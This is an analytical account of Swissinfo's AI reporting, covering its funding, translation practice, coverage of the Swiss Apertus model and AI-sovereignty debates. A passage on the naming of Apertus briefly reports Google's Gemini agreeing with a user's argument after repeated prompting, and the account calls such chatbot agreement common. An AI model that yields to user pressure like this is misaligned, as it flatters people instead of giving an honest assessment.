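# SWI swissinfo.ch's reporting on Swiss AI research and Geneva AI diplomacy

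## What Swissinfo is and how it produces its AI coverage

SWI swissinfo.ch (Swissinfo for short) is the international online news service of SRG SSR, the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation. It reports on Switzerland for foreign readers and Swiss citizens abroad, in ten languages at the end of 2026 and eight from 2027. It regularly covers artificial intelligence, and many of these articles are about research at Swiss universities and the technology's effects on Swiss life. Others come from Geneva, where governments negotiate over autonomous weapons and rules for AI more generally.

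By Swissinfo's own account, it began as the Swiss Short Wave Service, which went on air in 1935 and was often the only link home for about 200,000 Swiss expatriates during the Second World War. The station later became Swiss Radio International and was then replaced by the website, founded in 1999. SRG SSR is an association, not a state broadcaster, and had more than 23,000 members around 2020. It is funded mainly by a licence fee that Swiss households and companies have to pay. Swissinfo differs from the domestic channels in that the federal government pays about half of its costs directly.

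### Mandate and money

Under Article 28 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 24 March 2006 on Radio and Television* (2006), the Federal Council (the Swiss government) and SRG SSR periodically agree on the scope and cost of a service for foreign countries, and the Confederation refunds at least half of that cost. According to the Federal Council's *New regulation of the foreign offering from the SSR SRG* (2016), the service's mandate is to inform the Swiss abroad about their home country and to promote Switzerland's media presence abroad.

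The second part fits a little awkwardly with independent journalism. SRG SSR's *Factsheet Auslandauftrag* credits the foreign mandate with strengthening Switzerland's reputation, correcting false reports about the country and giving Swiss politics, business, culture and science visibility abroad. It also credits the mandate with securing Switzerland's "Deutungsmacht", roughly the power to shape how others interpret the country. Officials don't dictate articles as a result, but the public pays Swissinfo to make known work such as a language model from two Swiss universities, which is useful context for reading its AI coverage.

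Swissinfo has a large audience for a small country's international news service. It counted about 49 million visits in 2025, a tenth more than the year before. Around 70% of its users were outside Switzerland. About 440,000 people receive its newsletters.

The funding was stable for years. The Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of the SRG SSR agreement for the provision of information abroad* (2020) set the federal share at half of CHF39 million a year, which also covered the Italian-language site tvsvizzera.it and cooperation with the channels TV5 Monde and 3sat. By early 2026 the federal share was about CHF19 million, of which CHF9 million went to Swissinfo.

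Then the government tried to end its contribution. It proposed this as part of a wide savings programme that went out for consultation in January 2025. According to a Swissinfo newsletter, the Federal Council argued that the service dated from a time when the internet was not widespread, and that other media now carried plenty of information about Switzerland abroad. SRG SSR rejected the plan in its statement on the *Draft bill for relief package 2027* (2025). Parliament rejected it too, with the Senate voting narrowly against it in December 2025 and the House of Representatives by 104 votes to 84 in March 2026. In its report on the House vote, Swissinfo expressed some relief for "the platform you are currently reading" and wrote that federal funding appeared secure for the coming years.

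On 4 November 2026 the Federal Council approved a new agreement with SRG SSR for 2027 to 2030. Swissinfo's annual budget will fall from CHF18.8 million to CHF10.5 million, a cut of 44%, according to the agency report in La Télé's *Coupes dans le soutien fédéral à Swissinfo* (2026). The Portuguese and Japanese services will close, as will the site tvsvizzera.it. Swissinfo will still publish in German, French, Italian, English, Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The 44% figure slightly overstates the cut to Swissinfo itself because the old budget also funded tvsvizzera.it, as the trade outlet persoenlich.com explained in *SRG: Die Schweizer Stimme im Ausland wird leiser* (2026).

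Both chambers of parliament had refused to abolish the subsidy, but the law sets it as a share of the service's costs, which the Federal Council and SRG SSR negotiate. If they agree on a smaller service, the subsidy, which covers half the costs, also falls. SRG SSR said it was saving money because of the reduction in the licence fee. It had already announced CHF80 million of cuts across the company for 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss Broadcasting Corporation unveils cost-saving measures for 2027* (2026). The media union SSM called it a "black day" and demanded that the government reverse the decision.

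On 3 December the House voted 101 to 88 to add CHF2.8 million for the foreign services, as Südostschweiz reported in *Nationalrat bewilligt mehr Geld für Auslandsangebot der SRG*. The same day, the House rejected the entire 2027 federal budget by 113 votes to 65 (*Nationalrat lehnt Voranschlag 2027 mit klarem Mehr ab*, 2026), so the extra money was still not secured. Even if SRG SSR matched it, the total would fall well short of the CHF8.3 million that Swissinfo stands to lose.

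The cuts' effect on the AI coverage is hard to predict. Swissinfo loses 12.7 full-time posts, and SRG SSR's press office told persoenlich.com that more "curation" of existing content should reduce the impact, while original journalism stays central. But original reporting costs more than curation, so a smaller budget gives Swissinfo an obvious reason to rely more on agency text and machine translation, both of which it already uses a good deal.

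### The written rules

Swissinfo set out its editorial principles in a public statement around 2020. Its reporting must be independent of political and economic interests. Journalists must name their sources, justify any anonymity, and disclose relevant interests, including their own. Staff note corrections of substance openly in the article but fix typing errors without a note. Anyone may complain in writing to an ombudsperson who is independent of the newsroom.

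Two of these rules mean that a Swissinfo article on an AI model can comply fully with the principles and still contain no outside assessment of the model. News normally needs either two mutually independent sources or a citation of the original source, so a university's press release is enough for an article about that university's new AI project if the article cites it. The balance rule applies to the overall reporting on a subject, so a single article may present only one side. Both rules are ordinary practice in news work.

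Swissinfo's pages also carry the mark of the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which certifies news outlets based on how they organise and disclose their work. JTI's published report on Swissinfo, for instance, records that the outlet has an editorial mission statement and includes the text. Such information is useful for finding out who is responsible for what, but it is weak evidence that any particular article about AI is right.

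Swissinfo discloses its own use of AI in short notes beneath its articles, and the wording has changed over time. Under a report from late 2023, it said that an outside editorial team had written and fact-checked the story and that Swissinfo had used tools "such as DeepL" (a commercial translation program) to translate it into English. It did not mention anyone checking the translation. By autumn 2025, Swissinfo had added that a journalist reviews the translation for clarity and accuracy before publication. In the 2026 version, headed "How we translate with AI", it also names Google Translate and still says that a journalist reviews the translation. A link leads to a fuller explanation of how the newsroom works with AI.

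Swissinfo has consistently said it uses machine translation to free time for more in-depth articles. That is plausible, but the notes include no figures on how much time it saves or how often reviewers find mistakes.

### Kinds of article, and where AI appears

Swissinfo publishes several different kinds of article. Its own journalists research and write the original features. In autumn 2026, its science and technology pages listed a look back at the first year of Apertus (the language model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025), a piece on whether neutrality can survive dependence on American and Chinese technology, and an experiment in which two journalists tried to live without Big Tech. At least four items concerned data centres and their demand for water and power. Others dealt with deepfakes, young people's attachment to chatbots, and software that recognises wild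 animals.

Nearly all of these have a Swiss angle, even where the subject is global. For example, an article on chatbots that steer shoppers includes a reminder that Swiss companies cannot ignore them. No headline or teaser on the page named OpenAI or Anthropic, the two American companies whose models led the field at the time. Given Swissinfo's mandate, it is unsurprising that someone who followed AI only through this page would learn a lot about Swiss computing infrastructure and rather little about what the strongest systems could do.

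Agency copy is news that Swissinfo republishes from Keystone-SDA, the Swiss national news agency, or another outside agency. Much of the basic news about Swiss AI institutions reached Swissinfo's English readers this way. One example is *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI*, on the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative, a programme that pools the expertise of about a dozen Swiss universities and research institutions. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, lead the programme. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which houses the Alps supercomputer, provides the computing power.

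The initiative's central aim was to build large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that have learned from large amounts of text to process and produce language. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next. Developers build chatbot products such as ChatGPT by training such a model further and adding an interface for conversation.

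That launch story is based on a press release, which supplied its one quotation, from EPFL's vice president Jan Hesthaven, and the claim that Alps would give Switzerland a major competitive advantage. Swissinfo's *Swiss universities set up new AI institute*, which covers the same two universities later founding the Swiss National AI Institute, is sourced the same way. Both articles attribute their claims properly. They are good evidence of what the universities announced, but neither includes an independent view on whether the plans were realistic.

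Opinion pieces have their own section. In reader debates, a journalist poses a question and the public answers. The launch story included one hosted by the journalist Sara Ibrahim on whether AI would help or hurt people, and the debate had drawn 72 comments. Such comments show what some readers think, and Swissinfo says one of their purposes is to give the newsroom ideas for stories. Newsletters mostly link to articles published elsewhere on the site. The podcasts include *Inside Geneva*, which covers the international organisations in that city.

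Swissinfo uses machine translation across these categories, so a machine-translated text is not necessarily agency copy. Swissinfo's *Spring session wrap*, a 2026 article about parliament, names a Swissinfo editor, credits Keystone-SDA with additional reporting, and states that AI translated it from French. Readers need the small print at the bottom to tell what kind of text they are reading.

### One interview, three languages

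Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model* shows how many steps can precede an English article. Some weeks after the release of Apertus, amid complaints about its performance, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer science professor at the University of Fribourg, defended the model in an interview with the French-language newspaper *La Liberté*. Keystone-SDA based a news report on the interview. Swissinfo translated an Italian version of that report into English with DeepL, had a journalist review the translation and published it.

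The professor's argument remains intact. He said people had judged Apertus as if it were a Swiss ChatGPT, when it is a general language model that researchers, companies and public administrations have to adapt to their own tasks. The chatbots others had built from it were secondary, he said, and had caused the confusion. He saw its main advantage as openness, since the developers had published their entire training method. He also conceded that Apertus could not compete with OpenAI's models in size or training data, and that some applications might "hallucinate", or produce false statements that sound right.

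Other details were lost or altered in translation, as the English text shows. CSCS appears as the "Swiss Centre for Scientific Computing", a literal rendering of its Italian name. The professor contrasts Apertus with the "Far West" of big tech, which is what French and Italian speakers call the Wild West. The headline puts "misunderstand" in quotation marks, but the body of the article has "misinterpreted". These discrepancies are small, but they show that the professor's quotes are a translation of a translation, so his exact phrasing is too unreliable to base an argument on.

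The attribution has more serious problems. Some quotations open with one kind of mark and close with another, and several judgements that are evidently the professor's, including the warning about hallucinations, appear outside quotation marks, as if they were the newsroom's own. One sentence wrongly describes GPT-3 as "the previous version of ChatGPT". GPT-3 is a language model from 2020, while ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI launched two years later on a successor model. The reviewing journalist did not correct the error, which blurs the distinction between model and chatbot that Cudré-Mauroux was trying to draw. Readers cannot tell from the text whether the error came from him, the newspaper, the agency or the translation.

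The article also omits the interviewer's questions. It jumps from the size of the model to a warning that Switzerland's self-determination is under threat, so readers cannot see what prompted the warning. It mentions "several experts" who had faulted Apertus but doesn't name or quote them or give an example of a bad result, though it links to a separate Swissinfo piece on fact and fiction about the model.

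Swissinfo discloses most of this chain. It names *La Liberté* in the text and Keystone-SDA in the picture credit. The last line reads "Translated from Italian by DeepL/mga", where "mga" is presumably the initials of the journalist who checked the translation, and the standard note about agency news and automatic translation follows. Swissinfo does not mention the first translation, from French into Italian, so a reader who does not know that *La Liberté* publishes in French would think the professor's original words were in Italian.

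## Tests and user reports: how Swissinfo covered the Apertus language model

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its licence lets anyone download it, change it and use it commercially. Over the next fourteen months, Swissinfo covered its launch, its biases, some common claims about it and its first year in use. The newsroom tried the model itself, but most of what it reported about the model's quality came from people who build Apertus or work with it.

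### The launch article

Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, by Matthew Allen, appeared on the day of the release. Near the top, Allen put Apertus on a par with Llama 3, a model Meta had released in 2024, and added that Meta and other companies had since released more advanced ones. He did not explain who had made the comparison or with which tests. Still, readers learned that Apertus was behind the most advanced models, which they would not have learned from the developers' launch statement, EPFL's *Apertus*.

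The article's only quotation from a developer, EPFL professor Martin Jaggi, closely matches a sentence in that statement. Swissinfo gathered other quotations itself. Leandro von Werra, head of research at Hugging Face (the platform where people download the model), told Swissinfo that Apertus was "not totally unique" but a trailblazer for its scale and the computing power behind it.

Swiss industry was polite but cautious. The Swiss Bankers Association saw "great long-term potential" in a home-grown model, partly because banks must comply with local data protection and secrecy laws. Allen noted that UBS, the country's largest bank, was already working with OpenAI and Microsoft. Adam Gontarz of Swissmem, the machine-building and electrical engineering association, said that international products might sometimes be the most effective choice. The reservations were about whether companies would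 switch, and nobody in the article reported having tried the model.

The Verge's *Switzerland releases its own AI model trained on public data* credited "SWI" for the news and Engadget for spotting it, so at least two large American technology sites noticed Apertus through Swissinfo. The Verge also wrote that the model's training covered more than 1,800 languages, a figure missing from Allen's article, so it must have had a second source. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* gave much more technical detail than Allen's article and probably drew on the developers' documents.

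The Verge described the collection of training data slightly more favorably than EPFL did. Its subheading said that, according to the developers, the data came only from websites that "allowed scrapers", meaning programs that copy web pages in bulk. According to EPFL, the team respected machine-readable opt-out requests, and The Decoder adds that the team also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web. A site that had expressed no preference therefore counted as allowing scrapers.

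### How open is open?

Allen's article explained openness by comparing the use of a model like China's DeepSeek to watching a chef without knowing what went into the sauce. Swissinfo gave a more exact account a year later, in a box in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Sara Ibrahim's review of the model's first year.

The company behind a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters (also called weights), training code and data to itself, and customers use the model through a service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, publishes the weights so that others can run and adapt the model on their own machines, but may withhold the data and the full training code. The developer of a fully open model publishes all three. Swissinfo calls this last level "open source" in its box and gives Apertus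 and the American model OLMo as examples.

The developers of Apertus also published intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. The OSAI Index, which checks models against separate criteria such as documentation, access and licences, lists Apertus as having open data and open weights.

Full openness matters to people who want to know what the model learned from. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a programme that adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that the programme chose the model for this reason. Outsiders could also, in principle, repeat the whole training run, but few could afford to, because the developers used up to 4,096 Nvidia processors at a time. An open-weight model works equally well for an organisation that only wants to keep its documents on its own servers.

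Teo also noted that a fully open developer has to leave out some data, which weakens the model. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, reported that open models could help defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. This risk of misuse comes mainly from the published weights, so it applies to Llama and Qwen as much as to Apertus.

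### Fact, fiction and 1,800 languages

Users' first reactions were harsh. Some called the model "unusable" and said it failed the most basic questions. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* quoted a critic on LinkedIn who complained about the cost and described the result as "a modern art performance". The French AI expert Maxime Derian replied that early American and Chinese models had also been far from perfect, and predicted that Apertus would be useful within two to three years.

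On 6 October 2025, Swissinfo published *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, for which Ibrahim tested the model and put common claims about it to the developers and other experts. The article rated the first claim, that Apertus is Switzerland's ChatGPT, as "False", for the same reasons Cudré-Mauroux gave when defending the model in the agency report that Swissinfo republished. The verdict is correct, but Swissinfo had itself contributed to the confusion five weeks earlier by introducing Apertus in a headline as a "ChatGPT alternative".

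The article also addressed the claim that Apertus speaks more than 1,800 languages. Swissinfo's 2026 review and several other accounts use that figure, while EPFL's launch statement says "more than 1,000 languages" and the Swiss AI Initiative still lists "1000+" on the model's website. The figures are compatible, but they all count languages in the training text, and the model may not be able to hold a conversation in every one of them.

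About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English. The data totaled 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the share refers to tokens, roughly 6 trillion were non-English. Most of those are presumably in widely used languages like German and Spanish, which would leave very little for the smallest of the thousand or more languages on the list.

In *Apertus tested*, Christian Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg who specialises in automated text analysis, tried the larger model in several languages for the German technology site heise. Its French was excellent. It answered a Friulian prompt in Friulian, but began by repeating most of the prompt. In Ladin, it produced several sentences about edible algae and then kept repeating the same statements about their cultural and ecological importance. It did not understand a short question in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth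 national language, but it translated a paragraph into Romansh well. Winkler suspected that small amounts of training data caused the problems and thought that different settings might help.

These are single attempts, so they can't rank the languages, but they refute the simplest reading of the claim, since Romansh is one of the languages the developers advertised. In October 2026 the Romansh umbrella organisation Lia Rumantscha said that Apertus had become considerably better at translating into Romansh, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha: Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026). The organisation said its own translation system had contributed to this, so it was partly judging its own work.

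### Two prompts about bias

In December 2025, Swissinfo published the results of another test in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. Journalists asked Apertus to describe a person who "works in engineering, is single and plays video games", and it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich. They then asked it to imagine a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, and it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez.

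The second answer is also odd, because the stereotype of a Puerto Rican cleaner is more American than Swiss. More than half of the training data was English, and the model may well have learned it from American text.

Swissinfo also compared Apertus with ChatGPT. It found that ChatGPT described women and gay and bisexual people with words like "empathetic" and "sensitive", and men with words like "pragmatic" and "rational". Apertus gave similar answers but added that every person is unique and that one should avoid stereotypes. The article does not give the version of ChatGPT, the number of prompts or how often each adjective came up.

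A handful of prompts can show that a model sometimes produces a stereotype, but not how often. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a man in one answer and a woman in the next. If a prompt is tried once and the answer is stereotyped, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. Ten stereotyped answers in ten tries would put the rate above about 69% at the same confidence level, and a useful comparison between two models would need many more tries.

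Each prompt also combines a job with a family situation and a hobby, so nobody can tell whether engineering or video games led the model to make the first person male. A stricter test would change one detail at a time and repeat each version many times.

It would also need a standard to compare against. Most engineers are men, so a model that described 100% of engineers as men would exaggerate a real imbalance. A model that matched the employment figures would reproduce that imbalance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a fault. By contrast, the Bloomberg analysis cited in Swissinfo's article covered more than 5,000 AI-generated images, a large enough sample to support a statement about rates.

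Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, told Swissinfo that the team had filtered the data before training but had not corrected the model's answers afterwards. She said the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity and that the team would be interested in working with experts on it. Such filtering could hardly have prevented the Maria Rodriguez answer. It can remove a hateful web page, but an association between cleaning and Latin American women can build up from many individually harmless sentences.

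The "despite" in the headline suggests that transparency should have reduced the bias. Bianca Prietl, a professor of gender studies at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that transparent training data was not enough by itself. But because the data are public, a researcher could investigate the bias by counting how the texts describe cleaners and engineers and comparing that with what the model produces, which is impossible with ChatGPT. The comparison would be a big job, and Swissinfo didn't attempt it.

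Two months earlier, Swissinfo had published *Bias isn't just in algorithms but in the words we choose*, an opinion piece about bias in the model's name by Claudia Vaccarone, a specialist in inclusive communication. She pointed out that "Apertus" is the masculine form of the Latin word for "open"; the feminine is "Aperta" and the neuter "Apertum". She saw the choice as an example of the old habit of treating the masculine as universal, and as a small signal that technology belongs to men, though she did not call it a mistake.

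The piece makes an argument that its evidence only partly supports. Vaccarone cites research that people take masculine forms literally even when speakers mean everyone. That research is relevant to job advertisements, but it applies less clearly to the Latin name of a piece of software, because many people won't notice the name's gender. Vaccarone also reports that Google's chatbot Gemini raised much the same objection, then agreed with the argument after more prompting. Chatbots often agree when a user presses them, so this adds little support. None of this evidence shows whether Apertus treats women and men differently in its answers.

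### The first year in use

Swissinfo reported in its review that Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2026, but warned that downloads do not necessarily mean use. Eight weeks later, Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, an article from the French-language public broadcaster RTS, gave the number as six million and described that as enough to overtake the French company Mistral. This is a steep rise after four million in a year, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since the developers had by then released a new version and sixteen smaller models. Automated systems can also download a model repeatedly.

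Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative versions. These figures are more informative, but a "deployment" could be anything from a weekend demonstration to a government service. The best-documented foreign case is SEA-LION, for which AI Singapore adapted Apertus and several other models to Southeast Asian languages.

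Swissinfo's main example from Switzerland is the canton of Ticino, which needs to translate sensitive documents between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. Swissinfo wrote that the canton "has decided to migrate" to Apertus for automated translation and that its migration office benefits most. The developers' accounts agree. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes the administration as introducing the system, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the model as already powering it. None of these three accounts gives an error rate, and Swissinfo quoted nobody from the canton. Its source on Ticino was Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a local company that builds AI systems with Apertus and often recommends it to clients for translation.

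Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. Jaggi described it as an extension of the first release rather than a new model. The new version accepts images and audio as well as text, and the developers report better reasoning, instruction following and use of software tools. Swissinfo opens its review by saying that with this version Apertus "is closing the gap with its rivals".

The evidence for that is mixed. Artificialy and the Zurich digital agency Liip both found version 1.5 clearly better than its predecessor, and Liip thought the gap with commercial models had narrowed. But a model can improve and still fall further behind if its rivals improve faster. Binaghi said that Apertus still trailed other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as comparing and booking flights. Swissinfo also reported that the original 70-billion-parameter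 model was well behind open-weight models of similar size in the developers' own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The project's website describes Apertus as "competitive with top open models" of the same scale, which is hard to reconcile with those benchmarks unless "open" means fully open.

Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, gave the bluntest assessment. He estimated that Apertus 1.0 was already around two years behind the best US models at its launch, and called that "enormous" in a field that changes every three months. Swissinfo did not explain how he arrived at the figure, but it is plausible, because Llama 3, the model Allen compared Apertus to at the launch, was nearly a year and a half old by then and had not been the strongest US model even when it was new. The review has no equivalent estimate for version 1.5.

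Everyone the review quotes has some connection to Apertus. Lavrovsky works for the project, Artificialy earns money with the model, AI Singapore built on it, and Liip is a partner in Hack Apertus, a series of programming events around it. Their praise therefore deserves less weight, but their criticism deserves more than usual, because Artificialy gains nothing by telling a journalist that its preferred model started two years late.

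### Liip's figures

Liip is the most useful of these sources because it published numbers. It runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. The chatbot retrieves passages from the city's website, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Liip (2026) compared Apertus 1.0 with GPT-4o-mini, using the same retrieval system and documents for both.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion parameters) |
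|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 81% | 82% |
| Good answers | 72% | 55% |
| Faithfulness to sources (average score) | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Apertus usually gave an acceptable answer, but less often a good one. Sometimes it clearly did better than GPT-4o-mini. When asked about the rules for the city's waste dump, Apertus gave a detailed answer with phone numbers and sources, while GPT-4o-mini couldn't supply the rules. Liip calls its figures practical product metrics, not scientific benchmarks, because users' questions and the website's content kept changing.

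Swissinfo's review reported the faithfulness result without numbers. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip said that even version 1.5 lagged on this measure, which Liip considers the most important. Swissinfo defined faithfulness as how fully the available sources support every part of an answer. Invented claims would score badly under that definition, but Liip found that evasive answers do too, because the model failed to use available information. Kruckenberg also said that version 1.5 was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked enough information. A more careful model could therefore score lower, depending on how the metric counts such refusals.

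The review says that Apertus lags behind "commercial models" but doesn't name the one in Liip's published comparison, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. Apertus 1.0 did worse than it on two of the three measures, and its gap with the best models of 2026 must be far larger.

Liip also saw a positive trend in Apertus, whose share of good answers rose from 59% in October 2025 to 63% in June 2026 without a major update to the model. That rise could easily be chance, because GPT-4o-mini's monthly share ranged from 63% to 83% over the same period.

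In one test, Apertus gave a 2013 figure for Zurich's population. Kruckenberg told Swissinfo that an error about the city's population was not solely the model's fault, because the retrieval system had not selected the most recent source. If this was the same error, the explanation is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o-mini found the current number with the same retrieval system.

In its report, Liip tells organisations that put data sovereignty first and have well-organised documents that "Apertus already delivers". Kruckenberg was more reserved, telling Swissinfo that Liip had not used Apertus in any client project so far because "we felt it wasn't ready yet".

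## Expert interviews: AI sovereignty, neutrality and human-level AI

Even a Swiss agency that likes Apertus will not yet use it for clients, which raises the question of why Switzerland should pay for its own AI. The usual answer in Swissinfo's features is AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. These features, like Swissinfo's articles on neutrality and human-level AI, are based mainly on interviews with researchers.

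### What sovereignty would cost

*Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, a November 2025 Swissinfo article by Sara Ibrahim, compares Swiss public spending on AI with Singapore's. Switzerland had put about CHF100 million into the Alps supercomputer and CHF20 million through 2028 into the Swiss AI Initiative. Management and energy cost roughly another CHF10 million a year. Singapore had set aside $1.6 billion (CHF1.3 billion) for AI projects, more than ten times as much.

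The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Singapore's sum covers AI projects in general, while the Swiss sum covers only one computer and one research programme. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland live without Big Tech?* reports that the Swiss parliament also agreed in 2024 to spend nearly CHF250 million on a project that includes a sovereign cloud for the federal administration. The earlier article doesn't include this figure. A government cloud isn't quite AI spending, but if it were counted, Singapore's sum would be only about three and a half times Switzerland's.

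Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo that sovereignty would need "much bigger investments". He argued that public money attracts private money, as it did in Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s, and complained that the government was cutting research budgets instead. The article does not mention that these cuts were in the same savings package that would have ended Swissinfo's federal subsidy.

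Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI centre, expected Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times its current computing power within ten years. That is growth of 35% to 58% a year. Costs should rise more slowly, since newer chips do more work per franc. Both men run centres that would probably gain from a bigger budget, and the article quotes no economist on whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

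Salathé does not think Switzerland can buy complete independence. Controlling every level of the supply chain, including chips, power and data, is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland", he said. The country therefore has to decide how much partial independence is worth.

A spokesperson for the Federal Chancellery, the government's staff office, wrote to Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs constant spending on infrastructure and maintenance staff, and questioned whether that was sustainable. The spokesperson added that open-source models such as Apertus offer no extra stability, because a worldwide community of volunteers maintains them. This describes many open-source projects but fits Apertus badly, since public institutions develop it with public money. Swissinfo printed the claim without comment. A better objection would have been that the initiative's funding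 runs only through 2028.

Antoine Bosselut, a co-founder of Apertus, argued for a Swiss model in an October 2026 article by the broadcaster RTS that Swissinfo republished. He warned that the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. By then this was a realistic worry. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), in which EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) announced a November conference, listed export controls on the leading US models as one of two shocks in early 2026 that had made the dependence "concrete and urgent".

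That is a good reason to keep a usable model on Swiss machines, but the model does not have to be Swiss, because no company can switch off a copy of Llama or Qwen that a Swiss hospital has already downloaded.

In an interview with Swissinfo, David Shrier of Imperial College London argued for local models on cultural grounds. He likened the worldwide dominance of American chatbots to "digital colonialism" and thought models like Apertus could counteract it. A month later, Apertus produced an American stereotype of a cleaner in a Swissinfo test, which suggests that building a model in Switzerland is not enough to do this.

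Shrier and his colleague Aldo Faisal proposed a "federation of sovereign AIs", in which national AI systems would share data, infrastructure and research. A group in the UK has a similar plan called "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European states created together in the 1960s to compete with the American industry. Joshua Tan, who helped start the plan, said no country could compete with Big Tech on its own.

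Pooling would spread the cost of training, which most countries can't afford alone. But it would not give members their own supply of advanced chips, and each would depend on the others to keep paying. Swissinfo named no government that had committed money to either plan, and its only sources were people who had proposed the plans.

### Two journalists leave Big Tech

For *Can Switzerland live without Big Tech?*, Ibrahim and her colleague Kristian Foss Brandt tried to replace their American phones, email, cloud storage and AI tools with Swiss or other European ones. Ibrahim bought a Fairphone, a phone from a European maker, and installed /e/OS, an operating system based on Google's Android but without most Google services. She could no longer pay conveniently with her phone or open some work applications, and had to confirm logins by text message. Foss Brandt found that his Gmail address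 had become "a bunch of keys" to his bank, health insurance and much else. When he swapped WhatsApp for the Swiss messenger Threema, he had only one contact to chat with.

In these two people's experience, each American product had a replacement, and the trouble came from everything connected to the product. An interview about supply chains would hardly have revealed this, but two cases can't show how many Swiss could manage the change.

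Alongside the experiment, Swissinfo reported that American providers supply 78% of the cloud services Switzerland uses and that up to 80% of listed Swiss firms in critical sectors depend on US technology. It also repeated an estimate by Proton, a Swiss email company that competes with Gmail, that the average American user's data earns Google about $1,605 a year. That looks too high, because Google's parent Alphabet had total US revenue of about $170 billion in 2024, or about $500 per resident.

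Swissinfo's follow-up, *Can Switzerland work without Microsoft?*, is frank about the newsroom's own employer, SRG SSR, which depends on Outlook, Teams and Office. Its IT managers said they value standard tools and round-the-clock support. The broadcaster kept Microsoft after negotiating lower licence costs, but wouldn't tell its own journalists how much it pays.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is the article's main counterexample. Over about seven years it replaced Windows and Microsoft's office programs across much of its administration, though about 20% of workstations still need Microsoft licences. The government says it has saved more than €15 million in licence fees for an investment of €9 million. This is better evidence that a public body can leave Microsoft than the reassurances the article quotes from consultants who sell open-source services. However, it is the government's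 own account, and office software is easier to replace than a leading AI model. In an earlier interview, *'Switzerland must not give in to the Big Tech narrative'* (Ibrahim, 2025), a digital sovereignty expert said Switzerland could also become more independent in AI.

### The American chip rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced new limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* lists 18 exempt places, most of them in Europe. Switzerland was in the second category and faced a quota. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag, "We first need to understand the reasons for this."

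The measure was a regulation, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued as an interim final rule. Both this article and the sovereignty feature of November 2025 mistakenly call it an executive order, perhaps because Biden signed an executive order about AI data centres the same week.

In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Swissinfo had warned in its first article that the Trump administration might not adopt the restrictions. Yet six months after the announcement, Swissinfo wrote in its sovereignty feature that the measure had "dealt a blow to Swiss AI research and development", without mentioning that Washington had dropped it.

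The original threat to Switzerland's chip supply was also smaller than it looked. Citing CH++, a Swiss organisation that promotes science and technology, Swissinfo put the quota at 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or "around 16,500" of the latest chips. But the same article equates 5,064 million units with about 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15,800 units per chip. At that rate, the Swiss quota would cover nearly 50,000 H100s over the three years. A third of that is close to 16,500, so someone probably presented a yearly figure as the three-year total.

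The error affects the article's main comparison. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a graphics processor of the H100's generation. That would be about 65% of a quota of 16,500 but only about 22% of a quota of 50,000. Maria Grazia Giuffreda of CSCS told Swissinfo that the centre had enough chips for now. She said restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032 if they lasted that long.

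Salathé was more worried. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that achieved strong results with relatively little computing power. He argued that cheaper AI would increase demand so much that Switzerland would soon use up its capacity. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University was more relaxed. In *China-US rivalry over artificial intelligence*, he told Ibrahim that DeepSeek showed developers could build advanced systems without the newest processors. The two views are compatible. Efficient methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but competitors with more chips can use the same methods and go further.

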